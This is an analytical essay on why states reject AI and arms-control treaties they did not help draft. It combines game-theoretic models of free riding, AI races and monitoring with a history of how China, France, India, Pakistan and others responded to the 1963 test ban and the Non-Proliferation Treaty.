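Leaders of developing countries often express fear of a permanent hierarchy in their speeches. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the BRICS summit in 2025 that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. The fear has some basis in policy. In January 2025, the Biden administration published an export rule that gave 18 close partners nearly free access to advanced chips and capped exports to most other countries, including India, Brazil and the UAE. The Trump administration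 withdrew the rule four months later. India had long objected to a similar division in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Indian commentators have drawn the comparison with AI, but no known official Indian statement applies it to the frontier texts of 2026.

A government that worries about access may be satisfied if someone sells it chips or releases a good open model. A government that fears a hierarchy may not be, because it would still depend on the seller's permission. Even Canada, a close neighbour of the United States and one of the 18 favoured partners in the 2025 rule, was looking for ways to depend less on American companies by the following year.

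## Why do states refuse treaties they did not write?

A government may refuse a treaty that it wants to succeed. If other countries' restraint protects it anyway, it can benefit without restraining itself, which economists call free riding. Economists have studied this mostly in environmental treaties, and in their models many states stay out even when none of them dislikes the text. On frontier AI, an outside state may also be able to use the members' restraint to overtake them. Both motives would exist whoever wrote the treaty, but the states that write it decide how much each state gains by joining.

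### Free riding among ten states

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, sets out the standard model. Each state's payoff is bQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total effort of all states, q is the state's own effort, and b and c set the size of the benefits and costs. Each unit of effort benefits every state equally, including those outside the treaty, but only the state that makes the effort bears the cost, and each further unit costs more than the last.

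An outsider contributes 1, because beyond that point extra effort costs it more than it gains. Members choose their effort together and count the benefits to one another, so each of k members contributes k. With ten states, these rules give the following payoffs:

| Members | Effort per member | Total effort | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
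| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

Only three states stay in the treaty. A fourth state would get a net benefit of 15.5 outside it and 14 inside it, because joining would raise its own effort from 1 to 4, at an extra cost of 7.5, while raising total effort by only 6. Each of the three members gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so none gains by leaving. Total effort is then 16, compared with 100 if the treaty had ten members.

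All ten states would be far better off in a full treaty, where each gets 50. But a state that left would save 49.5 in costs and lose only 18 in benefits, because the other nine would continue with only slightly less effort. It would end up with 81.5, so the members would need a penalty of more than 31.5 to keep every state in. The usual example of such a penalty is the ozone treaty's restrictions on trade with outsiders.

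The other nine could instead threaten to give up if anyone left, which would cut the leaver's payoff to 9.5. The threat is not believable, because carrying it out would also leave each of them with 9.5, while continuing without the leaver would give them 41.5 each. Barrett notes that the same problem arises when states meet repeatedly, as long as they can renegotiate instead of carrying out a punishment that hurts them too.

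### Why real treaties have more than three members

The answer of three holds for one set of costs and benefits. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that three countries cannot sustain full cooperation on some problems, while as many as 200 can on others. Real environmental treaties are larger than the example suggests. They have 25 members on average, and more than three-quarters have over five, according to Harstad's lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*.

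Many of these treaties may be large because they require little. In other versions of the model, Barrett finds that a treaty can sustain full cooperation among more than three states, but only if they would have done nearly the same without it. The New Delhi AI declaration, with its many signatories and few demands, fits this pattern.

Harstad offers a more hopeful explanation, in which staying out of a treaty can hurt the country that stays out. Suppose a climate treaty limits emissions but lets each country decide how much to invest in green technology. If one country stays out, the others sign only a short agreement, because they expect it to return to the talks. During a short agreement they invest little, because a country with more green technology will have to accept deeper cuts in the next round. Their low investment hurts the absent country, so it has a reason to join at the start.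 Harstad therefore advises against announcing a treaty's length until states have committed themselves. Finke's plan for a five-year cap on AI training would give up this pressure. It is unclear, though, whether the mechanism would work for AI, where the investment that matters might be in safety research.

### A catastrophe can help, if states know where it begins

The model's result changes if too little effort causes a catastrophe. When every state knows exactly how much effort is needed to prevent it, and the loss would be large enough, no state wants its own withdrawal to cause the catastrophe. A treaty then only has to set each state's share of that effort.

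Barrett illustrates this with an experiment by Milinski and colleagues, in which ten groups of six students played for money. Every student had €40, and each group had to put €120 into a common fund over ten rounds. If a group fell short, each of its students had a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever money they had left. Only half the groups succeeded. Barrett thinks the others failed mainly because the students were not allowed to talk. With a treaty, each student would have paid €20 and kept €20.

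The loss has to be very large, though. In another of Barrett's examples, 20 countries must each contribute 30 to avoid a catastrophe. The group is better off avoiding it if the catastrophe would cost each country 50 or more. But a country that cuts its contribution from 30 to 1 saves 449.5 in costs and loses only 29 in ordinary benefits, a net gain of 420.5. It will reliably keep its promise only if the catastrophe would cost it at least that much. Below that, cooperation fails completely in this example.

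These results change little when states are unsure how large the disaster would be, but they usually no longer hold when states are unsure where the danger begins. Slightly less effort then makes disaster only slightly more likely, so each state is tempted to leave the extra effort to others. The danger threshold for frontier AI is very uncertain. The highest training limit that researchers have proposed is ten thousand times the lowest, and nobody can show that a run just above any of these limits would be dangerous.

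### When an outsider can race

In Barrett's analysis, countries that stay outside a treaty do no harm beyond failing to help. If nine of ten countries cut their emissions, they still get most of the benefit. Frontier AI is a weakest-link problem, so nine countries that limit their AI development may get no benefit if the tenth builds a model it cannot control. The tenth may also build a model it can control and gain power over the others. Fear of being left behind is therefore a separate reason to refuse a treaty, and it is strongest among the states whose participation matters most.

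Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyse this choice. Their report is about a proposed tamper-resistant processor, attached to AI chips, that could prove how someone had used a chip or block forbidden uses. To judge whether two rival powers would keep an agreement based on it, they use four variables:

- U(C) is the value to a state of both sides keeping the agreement, which they set at 1.
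- U(W) is the value of winning an AI race without a catastrophe, compared with U(C).
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W | D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to break the agreement.

Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, and losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state keeps the agreement if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) is less than 1, where U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the chance of catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the state's chance of winning if it defects. Aarne and Petrie treat joining as another round of the same game, except that one side may start well ahead. For a state deciding whether to join, P(W | D) is its chance of winning without a treaty.

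They suggest a U(W) of 1.5 and a P(doom) of 10 per cent. This P(doom) is roughly in line with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate for an outcome as bad as extinction was 5 per cent or more. With these values, winning is worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 after allowing for catastrophe, and a state should prefer the treaty if its chance of winning is below 1/1.35, or 74 per cent.

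A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would stay out, because racing is worth 1.08 to it and the treaty only 1. Its rival, with a 20 per cent chance, expects 0.27 from the race and would eagerly join. Aarne and Petrie say that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance might join under plausible assumptions. In this example, it would join if P(doom) were above about 17 per cent. The rival could also offer the leader concessions, which would have to be worth slightly more than 0.08 to the leader. The rival is 0.73 better off with the treaty, so it could probably make these concessions and still gain.

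(Aarne and Petrie also give a shortcut that doesn't follow from their own inequality. They say that no state should race, whatever its odds, if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), which would be 67 per cent here. The inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W), or 33 per cent.)

Setting U(C), the value of an agreement, at 1 for both sides assumes a very equal agreement, and this is the assumption most likely to fail when one side writes the text. Two evenly matched rivals would each expect 0.675 from a race, so both would accept a treaty worth 1. But suppose one of them drafted the treaty alone and set limits that suited its own laboratories, so that the terms were worth only 0.65 to the other. The other would refuse because it expected more from a race, even though it thought a race had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A fairer draft might have persuaded it to sign, even if the risk stayed the same.

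The formula works badly for a country that could never win the race, because Aarne and Petrie leave out a third option, staying outside the treaty while the two leaders restrain each other. Such a country expects to gain almost nothing from racing, so under the formula it seems to have every reason to sign. Staying outside is another case of free riding, which Barrett's model describes better.

### The Manhattan Trap

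Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. They accept two assumptions made by advocates of an American project: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

If both assumptions hold, a rival has good reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project succeeds, because afterwards the rival's nuclear weapons will no longer protect it. The leader could avoid an attack if the rival did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but this is unlikely to work at that scale. Or the race could be so close that the rival expected to win, in which case the leader would have no spare time for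 safety. Espionage doesn't solve the problem either, because the leader loses its lead if the rival can steal the research, and the rival has more reason to attack if it can't.

The state might also lose control of its own system. An AI able to defeat any army would be as dangerous to its makers as to their enemies, and a decisive advantage probably requires capabilities to improve too fast for methods of control to keep up. Even if those methods worked, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

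They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one to stop. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same conclusion with payoffs of 5 for mutual restraint and 3 for racing alone.

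With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. That threshold depends heavily on the value of 2 they give to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, which is still less than the 10 for mutual restraint, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the state would do better to race even if it fully trusted its rival.

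Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it does not build one, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. A treaty that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, and inspectors would not have to be certain of catching every violation to achieve that.

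### What the two arguments depend on

Both arguments assume that the rivals are two unified, rational states that judge the dangers in roughly the same way, and that losing to a rival is no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that the second assumption is unrealistic, since a government would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is bearable, racing looks somewhat better. The Manhattan Trap also depends on the military advantage being decisive and arriving suddenly. Without such an advantage, rivals have less reason to attack, but the leader also has less reason to race. A government that dismisses the risk of losing control of AI, as the Trump administration has, will not accept the payoffs in either model.

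Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, vary the harm from losing control and let it exceed the gain from winning. They find conditions under which both states pause, both race, each pauses only if it trusts the other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. Suppose the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. Under their formulas, the leader then pauses, whatever the laggard does, once the harm from losing control is about as large as the gain from winning. The laggard pauses only once the harm is about 3.7 times as large.

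The leader refused in Aarne and Petrie's example, while the laggard refuses in Roussel and colleagues' model, mostly because a pause means something different in each. In the model, a paused leader develops more slowly and safely, and still beats a racing laggard about two times in three. The laggard's only chance of winning is to take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour. If a treaty actually stopped the leader's work, the leader would have much more to lose by signing, so the terms of the pause may decide which of the two refuses.

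Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, rejects the trust dilemma and assumes that each country would most like to advance secretly while the other keeps its word. A successful secret advance is worth 3.2, mutual restraint 2.5, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the other advances 0.6. Signing is still possible if the two countries can carry out enough monitoring. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret. Monitors need only a 32 per cent chance of detecting the attempt in that time, because detection leads to an open race, and that risk reduces the expected value of cheating to no more than the 2.5 from mutual restraint.

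Monitoring at first takes away about 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains by avoiding the race. But both keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret advance would succeed sooner and monitors would have to work faster. By month 18.9 the burden of monitoring equals the whole gain, and neither country would sign voluntarily after that. Halving the burden extends the period in which they would sign to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the beginning. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the dates are only illustrations. The reasoning suggests a state might accept a treaty one year and reasonably refuse the same text two years later.

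### What the models leave out

In Gan's game the leader proposes how much monitoring there will be, and the follower can only accept or refuse. This describes a state facing a finished treaty quite well, but in the game it doesn't matter who writes the terms, because both countries want the least monitoring that works. Real drafters also argue about which chips count, who inspects them and who can change the rules later. A state that had no part in the drafting may doubt that the members will consider its interests when they amend the text. Existing organisations partly address this by reserving seats. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that 13 of the 35 seats on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, while the other 22 are filled by elections that take geography into account.

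The models also omit status. A government may reject a treaty because the text publicly ranks it below other states, even if the treaty would make it safer. India believes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ranks it this way. People behave similarly in the ultimatum game, an experiment in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many players refuse a small share, although it is better than nothing. Governments differ from laboratory subjects, but their voters may resent an unequal bargain just as strongly.

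A state may distrust verification because it fears that inspectors will miss a rival's cheating or that they will see too much. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a weapons programme under it that stayed secret until defectors exposed it. Coe and Vaynman, whose research Katzke and Futerman discuss, think arms control is rare mainly because the openness needed to prove compliance can also reveal military secrets. Gan counts the money and staff that monitoring requires but not this danger.

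Katzke and Futerman expect the problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because its development would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. This is hard to reconcile with Gan's description of a frontier laboratory, which uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. An inspector who checked the training would therefore also be close to valuable commercial work.

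Companies' concerns can become a national position. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it was concerned about proprietary information. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each nation as a single rational actor, although an American president also has to think about the next election. The cost of a cap on training would fall on a few large companies that can lobby against it, while the benefit would be spread over everyone. A government could therefore refuse a treaty that would benefit the country as a whole.

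A state may also doubt that it will receive what the treaty promises. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored the sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Any country offered chips or access to AI models in return for giving up frontier training will want to know what happens if the other side's next government changes its mind. None of these models includes that risk, and a generous offer does little to remove it.

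### Joining a treaty one dislikes

States also sign treaties that leave them worse off than before. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that powerful states can cause this without threatening anybody. If a group of states can go ahead on its own and still gain, the others can no longer keep things as they were. They must either join or be left out, and they may join because being left out is worse.

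Suppose an outside state values having no treaty at 10, membership at 7 and exclusion at 5. It would block the treaty if it could, but once the others have gone ahead, it signs. An observer can infer from the signature that the state preferred membership to exclusion, but not whether it approved of the treaty.

One of Gruber's main cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. A trade agreement between the United States and Canada took effect in 1989 and put Mexican exporters at a disadvantage in their largest market. Mexico asked for talks in 1990. Gruber thinks its government would have preferred to have neither agreement. Others reply that Mexico had already been opening its economy for several years and that its president wanted a treaty to make the reforms hard to reverse. Both accounts fit the timing, which makes Gruber's argument difficult to test.

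Gruber's argument and Barrett's model apply to different kinds of treaty. In Barrett's example, an outsider's payoff rises from 9.5 to 15.5 when three other states cooperate, so it is willing to stay out. In Gruber's cases, cooperation among other states lowers the outsider's payoff. A pause in AI training mostly fits Barrett's model, since it makes outsiders safer and may help them catch up. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose fits Gruber's argument, because outsiders would lose customers as soon as the first members closed their markets.

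The first members must also be better off going ahead alone, or nobody will believe their threat to do so. The United States and China together could probably meet that condition. A group of middle powers might not, because it would cut itself off from the countries that make most of the leading models.

### Does helping to write a treaty make a state join?

Statistical evidence on why states join treaties is easier to find than evidence on whether helping to draft them matters. In a 2010 article, Thomas Bernauer and colleagues studied how about 180 countries responded to some 250 global environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. Countries were more likely to ratify if they belonged to more international organisations and if similar countries had already ratified. The second result seems to favour Gruber, because in the ten-state example outsiders have less and less reason to join as membership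 grows. But similar countries also have similar interests, so they might have ratified at about the same time without influencing one another.

It is hard to estimate reliably how much helping to draft a treaty raises a state's chance of ratifying it, because states are not assigned to negotiations at random. The Council of Europe's AI convention shows how a simple comparison can mislead. Five of the 11 non-member states that helped to draft it have signed, while none of the non-members that stayed away has. But the states that stayed away cannot join yet, so the comparison does not show whether they wanted to.

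Even where every state is free to sign, those that send delegations tend to be the ones that already care about the subject, have the staff to attend and expect to like the result, so they might have ratified even without attending. Researchers call this a selection problem, and it has led them to question earlier findings. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade were much less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that much of the difference came from the kind of government that accepted the rule.

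The bias can also run the other way, because some governments attend to weaken or block a treaty they expect to dislike. A study that counted them would make drafting look less useful than it is for undecided states. A better test would compare states that got a place in the negotiations for reasons unrelated to their views, such as a rotating seat, with similar states that did not.

Such a test would still have to account for changes in the text, like the looser wording that American negotiators obtained in the Council of Europe convention. If a reluctant state ratifies a treaty because it was able to weaken the terms for everyone during drafting, a study that only counts ratifications will count that as a success.

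## How did states outside the nuclear treaties of the 1960s respond?

In the 1960s the leading nuclear powers wrote two treaties that restricted newcomers more than themselves. China and France never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, though both eventually stopped the tests it banned. They joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 only in 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan signed the test ban but have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three now have nuclear weapons.

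### The test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground as long as the radioactive debris stays inside the testing state's borders. American, Soviet and British negotiators finished the text in Moscow on 25 July 1963, and more than 100 states signed it within months. Any state could join, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept a veto over amendments. They had already set off more than 400 explosions in the atmosphere and could keep improving their weapons through underground tests, which were harder for a country just starting a weapons program.

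China denounced the treaty on 31 July. On the day of its first nuclear test the following year, it repeated the charge in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), calling the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" that would preserve the three powers' monopoly, and pointing out that the United States had since carried out several dozen underground tests. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* describes China's alternative, under which every state would destroy its nuclear weapons, dismantle its foreign bases and stop all tests, including underground ones, and heads of government would meet to discuss the plan. China risked little by proposing this, because no nuclear power was likely to agree.

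China also looked for allies. On 12 August Foreign Minister Chen Yi told Pakistan's ambassador that their countries should work together to expose the "fraud", according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963). Pakistan still signed the treaty that month.

China had decided to build a bomb years before the test ban treaty. Mao Zedong authorised the programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. A year later, he told the Politburo that "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing" (Burr, 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). The Soviet Union had promised China a sample bomb but broke off its help before delivering one. If China had joined the test ban, it would have had to carry out its first test underground and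 without outside help.

France had tested its first bomb in 1960 but did not yet have a hydrogen bomb. Kennedy asked Charles de Gaulle to keep France's position open and hinted at nuclear assistance (*Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*). The American ambassador wanted a more precise hint, but Kennedy and his advisers decided against it (State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*). De Gaulle announced on 29 July that France would not sign. He said the agreement "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us" (Time's *Cold War*). He also joked that many signatories had no means of testing, so asking them to stop was like asking someone not to swim across the Channel (Time's *France*).

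By October France had adopted a plan to test in the Pacific. Expecting a campaign against it, the foreign ministry sent every French embassy an explanation of its policy, the *Dépêche circulaire à tous les postes diplomatiques sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963).

### What American officials considered doing to China

Kennedy wanted the test ban partly to stop China from building a bomb. In January 1963 he told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the talks was to "halt or delay" a Chinese bomb, according to Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), a history based on declassified documents. That spring the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China sign, ranging from trade incentives and propaganda to sabotage, a naval blockade, air strikes and a nuclear attack on a single target. The Chiefs called overt force "unrealistic"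 because China could sign under pressure and then break the treaty, but they thought force would work better with Soviet approval.

Kennedy tried to get that approval. On 15 July he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev refused. He expected a bomb to make China more restrained, and he would not isolate China while France also held out. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Harriman did think that Khrushchev wanted to embarrass China by getting as many states as possible to sign the treaty.

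A month after Kennedy's instruction, the State Department publicly rejected a Chinese accusation that the United States and the Soviet Union were colluding to keep China from getting nuclear weapons (NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*). The denial was accurate mainly because Khrushchev had refused to cooperate. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a June 1963 diary entry by Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, about a White House meeting on the test ban. The entry includes a passage about an "accidental drop" on Chinese facilities that the official published record leaves out.

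American officials then considered acting without the Soviet Union. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as distant as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. The two governments set up a group to study the idea, and the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for air attacks that December, a few weeks after Kennedy's death.

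Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, examined the options more thoroughly in April 1964. He concluded that an air attack would take a great many flights, might miss undiscovered plants, and would gain perhaps four or five years before China rebuilt underground. Other countries might accept an attack if China was openly violating a worldwide arms control agreement, but Johnson expected China to test a bomb before anyone could negotiate one. MIRI's draft AI treaty, which would authorise strikes on outsiders' data centres, faces a similar timing problem.

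Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, made the opposing case. Robert Komer, a White House aide, summarised the debate in a memorandum that the State Department published alongside McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). Rowen pointed out that the Soviet Union had become vastly more dangerous in only the 15 years since its first bomb test. He thought China might do the same, push India into building a bomb, and share its technology more freely than the existing powers. He also thought an air attack with conventional weapons could destroy the two key plants. Other planners replied that nuclear weapons tended to make governments more cautious, and that an American attack might encourage Egypt to bomb Israel's nuclear facilities.

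On 15 September 1964, seven weeks before the election, President Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities by the United States alone but remained interested in joint action with the Soviet Union, according to a memorandum summarised in Burr and Richelson (2001), *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. Johnson agreed. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador turned down another American approach about joint action, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

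An attack could easily have failed. China's bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, but American analysts had expected it to use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. Robert Johnson had said the Lanzhou plant might be impossible to complete, although it had already started production. As late as August 1964 the CIA did not expect a test before the end of the year.

Burr and Richelson conclude that a strike would have done far more harm than good, since the bomb did not lead China to launch a general assault on its neighbours. Rowen's worry that China would share its technology was better founded. China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s, according to later American intelligence and press accounts.

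### How the atmospheric tests ended

France began testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific in 1966. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and the judges asked it to avoid spreading fallout over the two countries in the meantime. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and kept testing. In 1974, however, French leaders announced that testing would move underground, and the last atmospheric test was on 14 September. That December the judges ruled, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France. France therefore had a duty much like the one in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which it had not joined.

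In 1966, China rejected a new American attempt to bring it into the treaty, which it again called "a fraud", according to The Press' *Limited Test Ban* (1966). China carried out its last atmospheric test on 16 October 1980, and in March 1986 Premier Zhao Ziyang promised it would conduct no more.

France stopped testing in the atmosphere 11 years after the three powers signed the treaty, and China stopped after 17. The treaty probably helped to make fallout unacceptable and gave protesters a standard to cite. But both countries had tested hydrogen bombs and learned to test underground before they stopped, so neither gave up a weapon it wanted. They continued testing underground until 1996, when both signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Their part in negotiating that treaty may have encouraged them to sign, but they had also finished their test programmes by then.

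### The line drawn in 1968

According to Burr, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in late 1963 that American interest in a non-proliferation agreement was "95%" because of China. By the time the treaty was ready, China had the hydrogen bomb, and the treaty recognised it as a nuclear power.

Under Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a "nuclear-weapon state" is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons but must not give them to others or help others build them. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. In return, it gets a right to peaceful nuclear technology. All parties also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but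 the treaty sets no deadline.

A country that first tested after the cut-off date can join only as a non-nuclear state, which means giving up its weapons. The parties could change this by amending the treaty, but each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto.

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the Geneva committee that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in August 1967 they presented identical drafts. France never took its seat on the committee, and Beijing had no seat there or at the UN, where Taiwan still represented China. India's negotiators wanted the nuclear powers to halt and reduce their arsenals in exchange for other states' restraint, but got little more than a promise to negotiate.

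### France and China

France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968. Its representative said that France would not sign but would behave exactly as the parties did. This is an unusually clear case of a state complying with a treaty it had not joined, but compliance was easy for France because the treaty allowed it to keep its arsenal.

Exports were the main test of the promise. In 1976 France agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. IAEA inspectors would have had access, so the sale did not plainly break the treaty's rules, but Pakistan could have used the plant to make a bomb. France stopped signing such contracts later that year, and in 1978 it abandoned the Pakistani one under American pressure.

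China called the treaty a plot by the two superpowers, and in the 1960s its officials sometimes said that more nuclear states would make war less likely. Its policy changed slowly after the People's Republic took China's seat at the UN in 1971 and opened its economy at the end of the decade. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and said it would require inspections of its nuclear exports.

President François Mitterrand announced in June 1991 that France would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after inspectors had begun to uncover a secret weapons programme in Iraq. China said two months later that it would join too, when it was trying to end its isolation after the Tiananmen killings. China acceded in March 1992 and France in August. Both would also have been nuclear-weapon states under the treaty if they had joined in 1968, so neither got better terms by waiting. China's conduct did not change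 completely after it joined, since a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges in the mid-1990s.

### India, Pakistan and Israel

India lost a border war with China in 1962 and watched China test a bomb two years later. American officials had foreseen the problem, and in 1961 the State Department's planning chief, George McGhee, suggested helping India to test first. Secretary of State Dean Rusk vetoed the idea, calling it "a jungle path from which I see no exit", as Burr and Richelson recount. India later asked the nuclear powers for security guarantees but received none that satisfied it.

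The Indian government gave a different reason for refusing the treaty, which was that it was discriminatory. The treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons solely because they had tested one before 1967, while every other party had to forgo them. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister in 1998, called this "nuclear apartheid". India's acceptance of the test ban, whose rules were the same for every party, suggests that the complaint was more than an excuse. Still, India's security fears might have led it to refuse a fairer treaty too.

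In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground and described the test as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules for nuclear sales. From 1992 its members generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not accept inspections on all its nuclear facilities. India tested again in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power.

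The United States changed its approach in 2005, when President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume nuclear trade. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors, to keep its moratorium on testing, and to tighten its export controls. It placed 14 of its 22 reactors on the civilian list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, granted India an exemption on 6 September 2008 after resistance from several members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. The exemption gave India access to foreign fuel and reactors without requiring it to join the treaty or give up any weapons.

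Supporters of the exemption said that it brought more of India's reactors under inspection and recognised India's good record of not exporting weapons technology. Critics replied that it rewarded a state for staying out, and that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. Both sides had a point. India had accepted some of the treaty's rules, but only after the members had largely dropped the demand that it disarm. (India has since applied to join the Group itself. China has opposed this, partly because India is outside the treaty.)

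Pakistan's objection has always been mainly about India. Its government said for years that it would join the treaty if India did. It began a weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war with India, and tested in May 1998, 17 days after India's first test that month. Pakistan also showed how much damage a state outside a treaty can do to it. The network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, all parties to the treaty when the dealings began. Pakistan later asked for an exemption like India's but did not get one.

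Israel has neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons, though most outside experts think it had built its first by 1967. It voted for the General Assembly resolution endorsing the Non-Proliferation Treaty but did not sign the treaty. In 1969 President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding, and the United States stopped pressing Israel to join as long as it kept its weapons secret. Israeli governments have since said that there must be peace in the region before Israel joins.

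### South Africa, Argentina and Brazil

South Africa built six bombs in the late 1970s and 1980s, while its troops fought Cuban-backed forces in Angola and much of the world shunned it over apartheid. In 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw. President F. W. de Klerk, who took office the next year, had the bombs dismantled, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk disclosed the programme only in 1993. Some observers suspect that the white government also wanted to avoid leaving nuclear weapons to a black government.

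Argentina and Brazil never built a bomb, but their military governments each secretly developed ways to enrich uranium. Their diplomats objected to the treaty in much the same terms as India's. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Their presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two rivals set up a joint agency to inspect each other. This gave them most of the treaty's practical benefits several years before they joined it, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

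| State and treaty | First response | Later conduct | Years until accession | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, test ban | Denounced it as a fraud | Atmospheric tests until 1980 | Never joined | Could test underground |
| France, test ban | Refused and prepared Pacific tests | Atmospheric tests until 1974 | Never joined | Could test underground, and faced protests and a lawsuit |
| France, NPT | Promised to behave as a party | Restricted exports from 1976 | 24 | End of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's programme |
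| China, NPT | Called it a superpower plot | Aided Pakistan, then tightened exports | 24 | Economic opening and a wish to end its isolation |
| India, NPT | Refused it as discriminatory | Tests in 1974 and 1998 | Not joined | Suppliers exempted it in 2008 |
| Pakistan, NPT | Refused unless India joined | Tests in 1998, and the Khan network | Not joined | India stayed outside and armed |
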